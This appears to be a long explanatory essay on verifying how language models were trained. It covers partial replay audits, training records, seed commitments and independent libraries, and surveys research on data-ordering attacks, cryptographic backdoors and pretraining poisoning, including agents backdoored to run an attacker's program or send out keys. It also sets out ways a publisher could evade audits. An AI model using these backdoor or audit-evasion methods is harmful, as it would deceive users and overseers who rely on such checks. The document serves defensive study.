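Splitting the audit into pieces makes tampering easier to miss than in a complete rerun. Suppose the publisher secretly adds text to the batch at step 30,000, publishes the hash of the altered state, and continues honestly from there. An auditor who replays step 50,000 starts from the published state, which already includes the effect of the secret text, so her result matches. Every other step except step 30,000 would match too. If she had started from the beginning and used only her own results, all her hashes from step 30,000 onwards would have differed from the published ones.

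With one altered step, the chance that *n* randomly chosen checks will find it is

P(found) = *n* / 80,957

A thousand checks give about 1.2%, and 40,000 give just under a half. The chances improve quickly if the publisher has altered more steps. With 100 altered steps, the chance becomes approximately

P(found) = 1 − (1 − 100/80,957)ⁿ

and about 2,400 checks are enough for 95%.

These formulas treat every step as equally easy to reach. If 2,400 auditors each picked a random step and replayed the run to it from the previous checkpoint, they would compute about 120,000 steps in total, more than the whole run contains. Randomly choosing whole stretches between checkpoints would be more efficient. Replaying 25 of the 810 stretches would also give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered steps scattered over the run, and would take one H100 about 26 days.

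A publisher who expected such an audit would group the altered steps together. If all 100 lay within one stretch, a random sample of 25 stretches would include it only 3% of the time, and auditors would have to replay about 770 stretches, nearly the whole run, to have a 95% chance of including it.

The publisher may not need 100 steps. Donaghy and colleagues cite experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor. Those documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 9% of one main-phase step. It is a separate question whether a model would keep the backdoor after such brief exposure followed by weeks of training without poisoned data.

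The publisher could also swap in any weights it liked between one published hash and the next. For example, it could train honestly up to the last step, fine-tune a backdoor into the result as Paxton-Fear did for under $100, and publish the hash of the edited weights as the outcome of step 80,957. Only that step would fail a replay. An audit should therefore always include the end of the run, where no later training can weaken an edit. Replaying from the checkpoint at step 80,900 takes 57 of the larger steps, or about 28 hours on one H100. For the rest of the run, choosing steps at random is better than using a fixed list that the publisher could have predicted.

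The engineer can combine this with the 2% chance of a hidden edit that she started with. If auditors have replayed a share *c* of the steps, chosen at random, and found no mismatch, her chance of a single altered step becomes

P(edit | no mismatch) = 0.02 × (1 − *c*) / (0.02 × (1 − *c*) + 0.98)

At *c* = 3%, her estimate is still 1.9%. It falls to 1.0% at 50% and 0.2% at 90%. The audit does little to rule out an attack that needs only one step unless it covers most of the run.

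Donaghy and colleagues don't say how much of Open-1B outsiders have replayed, and they name no outside auditor. Gensyn links to an app for auditors, but there seems to be no published tally elsewhere, so outsiders may have replayed some of the run or none of it. A useful tally would list the steps replayed, the hardware used and the people behind each report. If anyone can file reports under any name, a dishonest publisher could certify its own altered step. Several independent reports per step would make that harder. False alarms are less of a problem, since anyone who doubts a reported mismatch can replay the same step.

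### Cheaper evidence about a training run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system meant to provide similar assurance without slow arithmetic or thousands of volunteers. It slowed the training of a model with 2.02 billion weights by a factor of at most 1.19 and raised memory use by at most 11%.

In Liu and Sharma's system, a second program runs alongside the training software and records every step. Each record contains hashes of the data and the running averages, and a fingerprint of the weights. To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each block of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that anyone who changes the weights without changing the fingerprint must alter many weights at once, which makes the change easier to detect in a replay. The program also replays a random sample of steps. It signs each record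 and links it to the previous one, so removing or replacing a record later would break the chain.

An outsider with little computing power can then check the records without retraining anything. She can also ask whether a particular document was in the training data, and the developer can answer without publishing its method. Open-1B's audit, by contrast, works only if the developer publishes everything.

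The program replays only some of the steps, so a trainer who cheats very rarely might escape detection, as with a partial audit of Open-1B. More seriously, the program runs on the computers of the company being audited. Liu and Sharma let the trainer control the training script, data, memory and storage, but assume that it cannot forge, extract or modify the program's obfuscated code without breaking the record. A company that managed to do so could sign a false history. That seems a large assumption about a well-funded developer that has the code on its own machines and as much time as it wants. Liu and Sharma acknowledge this as an engineering trade-off. They mention a cryptographic alternative that would not depend on hiding code, but chose the obfuscated version for its speed.

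Proof-of-learning (Jia et al., 2021) is an older method of the kind Huynh and Hardouin describe, with approximate checks between checkpoints. The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, and a dishonest trainer can exploit that allowance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites earlier work in which researchers forged such proofs. In the scheme it proposes, the trainer records how its GPUs rounded, so that an auditor with different GPUs can get the same bits. If the auditor's results still differ from the trainer's, a binary search through the stored hashes finds the first step where they diverge. The auditor has to retrain the model, so the scheme is closer to a full rerun than to a spot check.

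Proof-of-training-data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, relies on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well for a while after training on it. A verifier with a series of checkpoints can use this effect to judge whether the model saw the declared data in roughly the declared order. Liu and Sharma object that a model can show every sign of having learned the declared data and also have learned something else. The method is therefore better at exposing a developer that lists data it never used than one that trained on a few hundred poisoned documents without listing them.

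For someone worried about a small secret addition, a complete replay of Open-1B is stronger evidence than any of these. A replay of 3% of its steps might well be weaker than a Training Witnesses record, provided the trainer cannot tamper with the recording program.

### Pretraining only, with the publisher's library

Gensyn's audit covers only pretraining. Before the clinic could use Open-1B as an assistant, somebody would have to post-train it, which would change the weights, so none of the 80,957 hashes would apply to the result. To let outsiders audit a model like Instella-MoE from start to finish, a developer would have to make all six stages replayable. When a model learns from rewards, it also trains on text it has just generated, so the replay would have to reproduce that text exactly too.

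All the auditors also depend on RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues list it among the things they provide, but in their conclusion they call it "proprietary" without explaining whether the term refers only to the licence or means that outsiders cannot read the source code. If auditors can't read it or build it themselves, they all run the same program from the company they are auditing, so a single fault could affect every match. A poster on reproducible operators by researchers from New York University and Gensyn won the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's 2026 Best Poster Award, but the award doesn't replace an independent review of the code.

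Gensyn has a commercial reason to want people to trust the RepOps library, which it presents as part of a planned market where people rent computing power from strangers and need to verify the work. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the network around the company also has a cryptocurrency token and runs betting markets in which an AI model decides the outcome, using software that gives identical bits on any supported hardware. The figures for cost and reliability therefore come from an interested party. That doesn't make the Open-1B results wrong, and outsiders can test them more easily than most companies' claims.

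The development of Open-1B shows how a fault in the library could pass an audit. In an earlier version of the run, Gensyn noticed that the gradients were slowly growing after about 116 billion tokens. An error in its own 8-bit code was returning zero gradients for part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. Gensyn found the error because the training curves looked odd, and corrected it. Anyone who had replayed those steps with the faulty code would have computed the same zeros and obtained matching hashes.

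## Checking the recipe, the random seed and the software

A match shows that the publisher used the declared recipe, whatever that recipe does. The gradient bug in the earlier version of Open-1B would have passed an audit, and so would a deliberate flaw. Someone therefore has to read the recipe, and the training script is only part of it:

| Part of the recipe | What an inspector has to find out | A problem that would reproduce perfectly |
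|---|---|---|
| Loss function | What training rewards and penalises | An extra term that favours certain outputs |
| Data order | Whether a fixed rule generates it | A hand-picked sequence |
| Starting weights | Whether they come from a seed or from another model | A download that already has a backdoor |
| Seed | Who chose it, and when | The most useful of a million candidates |
| Tokenizer | Which text its vocabulary came from | An odd token that nobody uses except as a trigger |
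| Filters | What they remove and what they let through | No filter for weapons instructions |
| Post-training data | What each stage teaches | Worked answers that recommend one company's products |
| Graders and reward models | How they score answers, and where they came from | Higher scores for insecure code |

A reviewer can read the loss function and the ordering rule as ordinary code. The tokenizer's vocabulary, the reward models and some of the filters come from earlier training, so the same questions apply to them as to the model itself.

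### Reordering clean data

Data order looks harmless, because every order contains the same documents. But the effect of a batch depends on the batches that came before it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, express this with an approximation for the weights after *N* steps of a simple training method:

*w*ₙ₊₁ ≈ *w*₁ − η Σ *g*ⱼ + η² Σ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ

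Here η is the step size, *g*ⱼ is the gradient of batch *j* at the starting weights, and *H*ⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same whatever the order of the batches. The second covers only pairs in which batch *k* comes before batch *j*, so an attacker can change it by rearranging the batches.

Shumailov and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A normally trained network classified 90.5% of the test images correctly. When the attacker changed the order of whole batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also moved images between batches, sorting them by how badly a stand-in network predicted them, accuracy never got above 31%. On a small network that sorts news articles by topic, changing the order of whole batches made hardly any difference, but moving articles between batches could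 cut accuracy from 91% to 57%.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker had to choose which images to use as well as their order. The attacker calculated how a batch of poisoned images would change the weights, then searched the clean images for a batch that would change them in nearly the same way, so some images could appear repeatedly and others not at all. The trigger was a flag-like pattern covering 30% of the picture. With one attempt per test image, the attack success rate averaged 91% when the attacker could see the network during training, and was at best 68% when the attacker had to use a stand-in network. Altering the training images directly gave a rate of over 99%. With a different trigger, nine white lines, the rate was only 34%, compared with about 11% for an unattacked network.

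The results show that a corpus can pass every inspection and still produce a bad model. The attack code could be in the data loader, the storage system or even the disk. But the experiments used small classifiers, and the image networks went through the same data many times, so the results don't show that an attacker could plant a useful backdoor in a large language model this way.

A fixed public ordering rule deals with most of this. If the order follows from a seed and a list of files, as in Open-1B, an auditor can compute it herself, and her hashes will differ from the published ones if the original run rearranged, repeated or dropped any documents. The publisher can still choose the inputs to the rule but can no longer pick each batch to suit the current weights.

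That leaves the publisher a little influence over the order of the data. Suppose a publisher wants 250 particular documents to come in the last 1% of training, where little later data can weaken their effect. A random order puts two or three of them there on average. By trying a million seeds, the publisher could probably find an order that puts 13 there. Each seed has a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of putting all 250 there.

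### A backdoor made of random numbers

Random numbers also set the starting weights, where the theoretical results are more worrying. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The researchers call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

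Their first theorem covers any classifier, but the backdoor is hidden only from testers who are limited to submitting inputs and seeing outputs. The theorem assumes, as nearly all of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The firm adds a signature checker to the model, which overrides the normal decision when the input contains a valid digital signature. Testers will practically never produce a valid signature by accident, so they don't see the override. Reproduction would expose this backdoor, because honest training doesn't produce a signature checker.

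The second theorem holds even against testers who have all the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, networks with a single hidden layer of random features. In the main version the model computes

*f*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)) )

where *x* is the input. The vectors *g*ᵢ and offsets *b*ᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest firm draws the *g*ᵢ so that they look random, but their product with a secret key *k* is always close to a half-integer (½, 1½, 2½ and so on). Adding *k* to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(*z* + ½)) = −cos(2π*z*), every feature changes sign, and so does the decision.

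A tester would have to solve a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, to notice anything wrong with the *g*ᵢ. The theorem assumes that even quantum computers can't solve such problems efficiently, and the newest encryption methods rely on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different hardness assumption, for one-hidden-layer networks that use ReLU, a very common alternative to the cosine.

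In this version, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the randomness. If it publishes its random features as a file, anyone who reruns the training from that file gets the same weights and the same backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a model could likewise have a backdoor despite a formal proof that the firm ran the training correctly, unless the proof also covers the source of the random numbers.

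In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the attack with two standard scientific Python libraries. They found no difference between backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests. One of their methods draws ordinary random features and keeps the few that line up with the key.

A publisher who has to generate all the features from one seed can't discard the inconvenient ones. If a feature must come within 0.05 of a half-integer, about one random feature in ten will qualify. The chance that 100 features in a row all meet this condition for a given key is then 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, while a 64-bit seed has only about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible values. A seed combined with a standard, public generator therefore rules out this construction, even if the publisher picks the seed.

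### How far this reaches language models

Neither theorem shows that someone could hide a backdoor in a language model's seed. The second construction leaves the hidden layer at its random initial values, whereas training normally changes a language model's weights over tens of thousands of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, but a pre-trained model's weights follow no known formula. Collins and colleagues also point out that the trigger is a small vector added to the input, so the altered input must still make sense. Such a vector can be added to the numbers in a loan application, but it's unclear what adding one to a sentence would mean.

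Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers, again by changing only how the trainer generates random numbers. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that give almost the same output, which could help them evade a recognition system. But the first layer must still be random and frozen, and the other layers must neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if the honest version also goes through obfuscation, a kind of cryptographic scrambling. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls the necessary technique impractical. An auditor who found it in a published recipe would have good reason to ask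 what it was for.

### Who chooses the seed

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes an easier way to abuse starting weights, in which a dishonest trainer declares "random" weights that are already close to the model it wants. Statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule this out. In the extreme case, the trainer declares the finished model as the starting point. An inspector should therefore require that the starting weights for pretraining be generated from a seed with a standard generator. If a later stage starts from another model, that model needs its own audit.

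Choi and colleagues propose calculating the seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*)

*H* is a hash function, the *d*ᵢ are the documents, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses so that it can run several experiments. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the data order. This makes it very hard to design documents around the exact weights the model will have when it trains on them. But *r* alone gives the trainer 4.3 billion seeds to choose from, and it can get more by adding a harmless document.

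A public draw would be better. The publisher first publishes a hash of the corpus, code and settings, and names a future event that it can't influence, such as next Saturday's national lottery. It then calculates the seed from the hash and the winning numbers. By the time the publisher learns the seed, it can't change the recipe without changing the hash. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar remedies, in which the random numbers come from the client or from several servers working together, at least one of which is honest.

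If the publisher chose the seed freely, a match shows that this seed leads to these weights, but not how many other seeds the publisher tried first. Open-1B's seed is 42, a popular in-joke among programmers, and a search through a million seeds would be unlikely to end there. However, Donaghy and colleagues' ordering rule also uses the names of the four text collections, so a publisher with the same rule could keep 42 and try different names instead. Drawing the seed publicly after the hash is published would prevent both kinds of search.

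Such a commitment wouldn't cover everything. A publisher could make many of them and mention only the one whose model it liked, so it should also list the runs it abandoned. Developers can also make changes during training, as they did with Marin's 32-billion-weight model, when they can already see how the run is going. Choosing the seed by lottery doesn't constrain later decisions, such as one made at step 75,000.

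This precaution seems worth the small effort because cryptographic backdoors have so far been hidden in randomness and in direct edits to the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoned examples hide backdoors less well. If an attacker can teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers through labelled examples alone, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by rerunning the same training. Rules that are too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

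The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. It doesn't help her find the first input that does, or notice that there is a backdoor. It also doesn't cover training texts that an attacker has designed around a secret key. Still, if auditors have replayed the whole run from a publicly drawn seed, there are fewer ways to hide a backdoor.

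### When every auditor runs the same software

The auditors still have to trust the program that does the replaying. Ken Thompson explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a binary, and is usually itself compiled by an earlier version. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions, one that inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and one that inserted both additions whenever it compiled the compiler's own source. He could then delete every trace of them from that source. Anyone who compiled the clean compiler source with the existing binary got another compromised compiler.

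If *C* is the compromised compiler binary and *s* is its clean source code, then *C*(*s*) = *C*. A thousand people could use *C* to rebuild the compiler from *s*, and all their hashes would match.

David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler *T* from an unrelated source. The tester computes

*A*₁ = *T*(*s*) and *A*₂ = *A*₁(*s*)

and compares *A*₂ with *C*. The first result, *A*₁, looks different from *C*, because *T* has its own way of writing machine code. But if *T* is clean, *A*₁ does exactly what the source tells it to do. When it compiles the same source again, the result should be the compiler that *C* claims to be, down to the last bit. If *C* has Thompson's additions, the comparison fails. *T* may have bugs or even backdoors of its own, so long as they don't affect this particular compiler.

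A training library could have the same kind of trap. Suppose RepOps, the library behind Open-1B's audit, contained a few lines that slightly altered the gradients whenever a certain phrase appeared in a batch. The original run and every replay would include the alteration, and every hash would match. Replaying on different kinds of chip gives some protection, since a trap in Nvidia's compiler, for instance, would probably cause a mismatch on a Mac. But a trap in the library's own source code would run on every device.

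Auditors can use Wheeler's method on the compiler that builds the library, but for the library itself they would need a second implementation, written by other people from a public specification. Wheeler's method includes a second round of compiling that removes harmless differences. Training has no such round, so the new library would have to produce exactly the same bits without one. It would have to split the text into the same tokens and put the documents in the same order. It would also have to round in the same places, add in the same order (including across machines), convert numbers to 8-bit integers by the same rule, and match functions such as the exponential to the last digit.

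This is a lot of work, but fixed arithmetic makes the result unusually clear. The specification allows only one answer for each step, so any difference means that one of the two libraries has not followed it. Ordinary training software can't give such a clear result. In *Numbat*, Tran and Dang (2026) wrote a complete training system and checked it against the usual software, from single operations up to the finished model. They found ten discrepancies that had caused no visible failure. In a companion study on fine-tuning language models, the same kind of comparison exposed 17 faults that developers working with one implementation had missed. The finished model in *Numbat*, which finds objects in pictures, scored 0.4956 on a standard accuracy measure, against a published 0.502 for the original. A gap that small is reassuring about bugs, but a deliberate change to the model could easily cause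 a difference no larger than this.

The second library doesn't need to be fast, because auditors can run it on a sample of steps instead of all of them. The sample might miss a trap that affects only a few steps, for the same reasons that a partial audit might miss a single altered step.

### Harm that nobody hides

A recipe can also be harmful when its publisher conceals nothing. A company might train a companion chatbot with rewards for keeping people talking as long as possible, publish the reward function, and invite anyone to reproduce the model. Another might decide not to filter instructions for growing dangerous viruses out of its training data and explain why in its documentation. Both models could still be reproduced exactly from a publicly drawn seed on two independent libraries.

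Reproduction does make the declaration more reliable, because a full match shows that the developer hasn't falsified its self-reported list. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor can aim her tests better if she knows, say, that the model learned from texts about breaking into computers or that it had safety training. A hash gives no evidence about whether the contents are acceptable, which is a judgement about the model's purpose and likely users.

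Unlike the corpus, the code that the developer wrote for this particular run is mostly short enough for people to read. Within days, a few experienced programmers could probably check the loss function, the ordering rule and the rule for skipping updates, and they would notice a reward for long conversations. They would find it harder to predict what a subtler reward would do to the model after 80,000 steps.

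The reply is much weaker for the underlying software. Tran and Dang write that a normal installation for training on GPUs takes up gigabytes and contains hundreds of packages. They also observe that the real recipe is whatever the software does, including default settings that no paper mentions. Nobody reads all of that before an audit. Even in xz, a much smaller project, a backdoor got past the people responsible for reviewing the code.

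Reading the recipe helps least with graders, which score a model's answers when it learns from rewards in post-training. A grader for mathematics may be a short program that compares each answer with the correct one, and a reviewer can check it in minutes. A grader for helpfulness or harmlessness is often a reward model, which is another file of weights, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If someone poisoned those choices, the fault can pass through the reward model into the final model, a route that Kaneko's proof also covers. Rerunning only the last stage would reproduce the fault without showing where it came from.

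An inspector should therefore ask for the corpus and recipe of the reward model and of any model that wrote training data. If the reward model is an open-weight model from another company, she can hash its weights but may be unable to trace how it was trained. If it is a closed model that the developer used over the internet, she can't even repeat the scoring once the provider updates or withdraws it, and has only the developer's record of the scores.

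## How much poisoned text is enough, and whether it survives later training

A model trained with a faultless recipe still learns whatever is in the corpus. Researchers used to state how much poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the corpus, which made models with very large corpora look fairly safe. For Olmo 3's corpus, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, more than one person could write. More recent experiments suggest that for some simple backdoors the percentage hardly matters and a few hundred documents are enough. It is less clear whether such a backdoor would still work after post-training.

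### Gibberish from 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds.

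The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity expresses how improbable a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*m*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th of *m* tokens. A text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

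The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest, which had more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each case, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

### Why the count mattered more than the percentage

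Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to undo what the model learned from poisoned text. Neither explanation is established, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments.

In one of these, the researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training with poisoned text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. This was possible because Pythia's developers had published the code and the intermediate checkpoints, including the running averages. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

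They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the same switch and fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *k* is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to get the same success rate with 100,000 training examples as with 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit about as well.

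How the poison is spread over the training steps also matters somewhat. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the Pythia model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps with poison. In a run with fully poisoned batches, the German backdoor needed about four such batches, or some 4,000 sequences. This makes one of the attacks on a partial audit of Open-1B look harder. A publisher who hid 250 poisoned documents in a single undeclared step would probably get a much weaker backdoor than one who spread them over the run, although the publisher could avoid this problem by editing the weights directly at that step.

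Percentages remain useful for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with the overall loss of quality when a share ε of the training tokens is corrupt. It measures the loss as

Δ(ε) = *P*(ε) / *P*(0) − 1

where *P* is the model's perplexity on clean text. In its experiments, the sensitivity to ε changed with the size of the model and the length of training. But someone planting a backdoor wants Δ to be as close to zero as possible, so that nobody notices.

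### Backdoors that outlast post-training

The clinic's engineer would use a post-trained model, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already studied this with larger amounts of poison in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. They then turned the models into chatbots using only clean data, training them first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

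They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

| What the poison taught | Trigger needed? | Did it survive post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the text the model was given, including private instructions | Yes | Yes, and the larger models leaked more |
| Prefer one product over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | Yes, on comparisons phrased in new ways |
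| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |

The third attack may be the most relevant to a clinic, because a model that favours one manufacturer's drug would do so for every user, without a secret word. In the fourth case, safety training seems to have overwritten the backdoor, although the trigger still often made the model produce incoherent text.

The gibberish attack was the only one Zhang and colleagues repeated with less poison. It still survived when poison made up 0.001% of the training data, about a million tokens. Their models trained on about 5% of the full corpus, so the experiment only approximated a complete training run.

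### An agent that runs an attacker's program

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but a backdoor can do far more damage in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three such agents from scratch, using the published designs of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, with 0.1% poison. They then post-trained the models without poison, using about 144,000 worked examples, 9,369 pairs of answers, and rewards for solving 200 command-line tasks.

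The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time, so one fixed command would let them do almost anything on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there might well type herself.

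The researchers used about 1,000 prompts for each trigger and gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt. The table shows results after all post-training, averaged over three seeds. A prompt counts as a success within 32 attempts if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

| Weights | Trigger | Success within 32 attempts | Success per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
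| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and one success can be enough. It also makes a weak backdoor look stronger. If the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of working on every prompt, about 44% of prompts would succeed within 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor must work fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

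The results also depended heavily on the seed. With the file path as trigger, success rates within 32 attempts ranged from 24% to 84% across the three models with 1.7 billion weights. A dishonest publisher could therefore train several models on the same poisoned corpus and release the one with the strongest backdoor, which is another reason to draw the seed publicly.

The poisoned models did about as well as the unpoisoned ones on clean tasks. Those with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned models. After post-training, they got the first word of a command right in 67.2% of cases, against 64.6%, and the whole command right in 11.5%, against 11.9%. None of the poisoned agents issued the malicious command on an ordinary test of command-line tasks after post-training.

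Poisoned documents that described the behaviour in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% in the table, whereas those that imitated a conversation with an agent led to 3.2%. The prose documents were also less conspicuous. Hu and colleagues suggest that they taught the model a supposed fact, and that clean post-training contained nothing to correct it.

### Comparing the budgets

At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, mostly with the rare string and always with a single seed. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies. For the agent, it gives success rates within 32 attempts.

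| Study | Behaviour | Poison tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | Worked up to 13 billion weights, before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | Survived post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a program, rare string | 500,000 | 1.4% at 4 billion weights, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a program, rare string | 10 million | 0.8% at 4 billion weights, after post-training |
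| Hu and colleagues | Running a program, rare string | 100 million | 20.0% at 4 billion weights, after post-training |

The 20.0% comes from the most successful of the three seeds that make up the 10.5% average. Of the two smaller budgets, the smaller had the higher success rate, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. At 500,000 tokens, a single attempt succeeded only 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 attempts.

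With 250 documents, the agents never issued the malicious command. The comparison with the gibberish experiment is not quite fair, however, because these documents were about 200 tokens each, against 1,680 for the gibberish ones. The gibberish experiment used 420,000 poisoned tokens in total, which is closer to the roughly 500,000 in the 2,500 documents that produced the 1.4% result.

The same number of documents also gave different results at different model sizes. In runs with about 25 training tokens per weight, 50,000 documents with the rare string gave rates of 0.6% at 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, again within 32 attempts. Each size was run with only one seed, so these figures may largely reflect luck, and they don't establish a rule.

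The claim that 250 documents can poison any model therefore goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic, which took part in the gibberish study, limits the finding in its summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Producing nonsense after a certain phrase is about as simple as a backdoor can be. A poisoned agent has to reproduce an exact command, in a format that the poisoned documents never showed, after three further kinds of training. This seems likely to take more poison, but nobody has measured how the amount needed grows with the difficulty of the behaviour.

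The web pages in Open-1B's corpus average about 1,250 tokens, so an outsider could supply 420,000 poisoned tokens with about 340 typical pages, which one person could put online. To supply 0.1% of the 400 billion tokens used in training, the same attacker would need about 320,000 pages. A publisher who controls the corpus could add either amount with little effort.

### When later training removes a backdoor

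Post-training can strengthen a backdoor as well as weaken it. In Hu and colleagues' largest agents, after pretraining, the file path triggered the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts for only 30% of prompts. Training on worked examples raised this to 92%. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so it could hardly show the behaviour. The two kinds of post-training that followed barely changed the rate.

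Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found the opposite effect in finished models they had backdoored by fine-tuning. The trigger made a programming agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. Training on clean worked examples cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% with 7 billion and 7% with 30 billion, with one attempt in each of 100 tests. Training with rewards then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. They also showed that an attacker who prepared the 7-billion-weight model before release could keep the rate at 74% after the worked examples and 76% after the rewards.

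The attacker in that experiment supplies a finished model that someone else then adapts, so a full rerun of the declared training would expose the backdoor. A rerun would not expose the backdoor Hu and colleagues planted, because their poisoned text is in the training corpus.

In some other experiments, later training weakened or removed the effects of poisoning. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model for 250 steps on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the switch to German almost vanished. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), larger models kept less of the effect of poisoned online comments after fine-tuning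 than smaller ones did.

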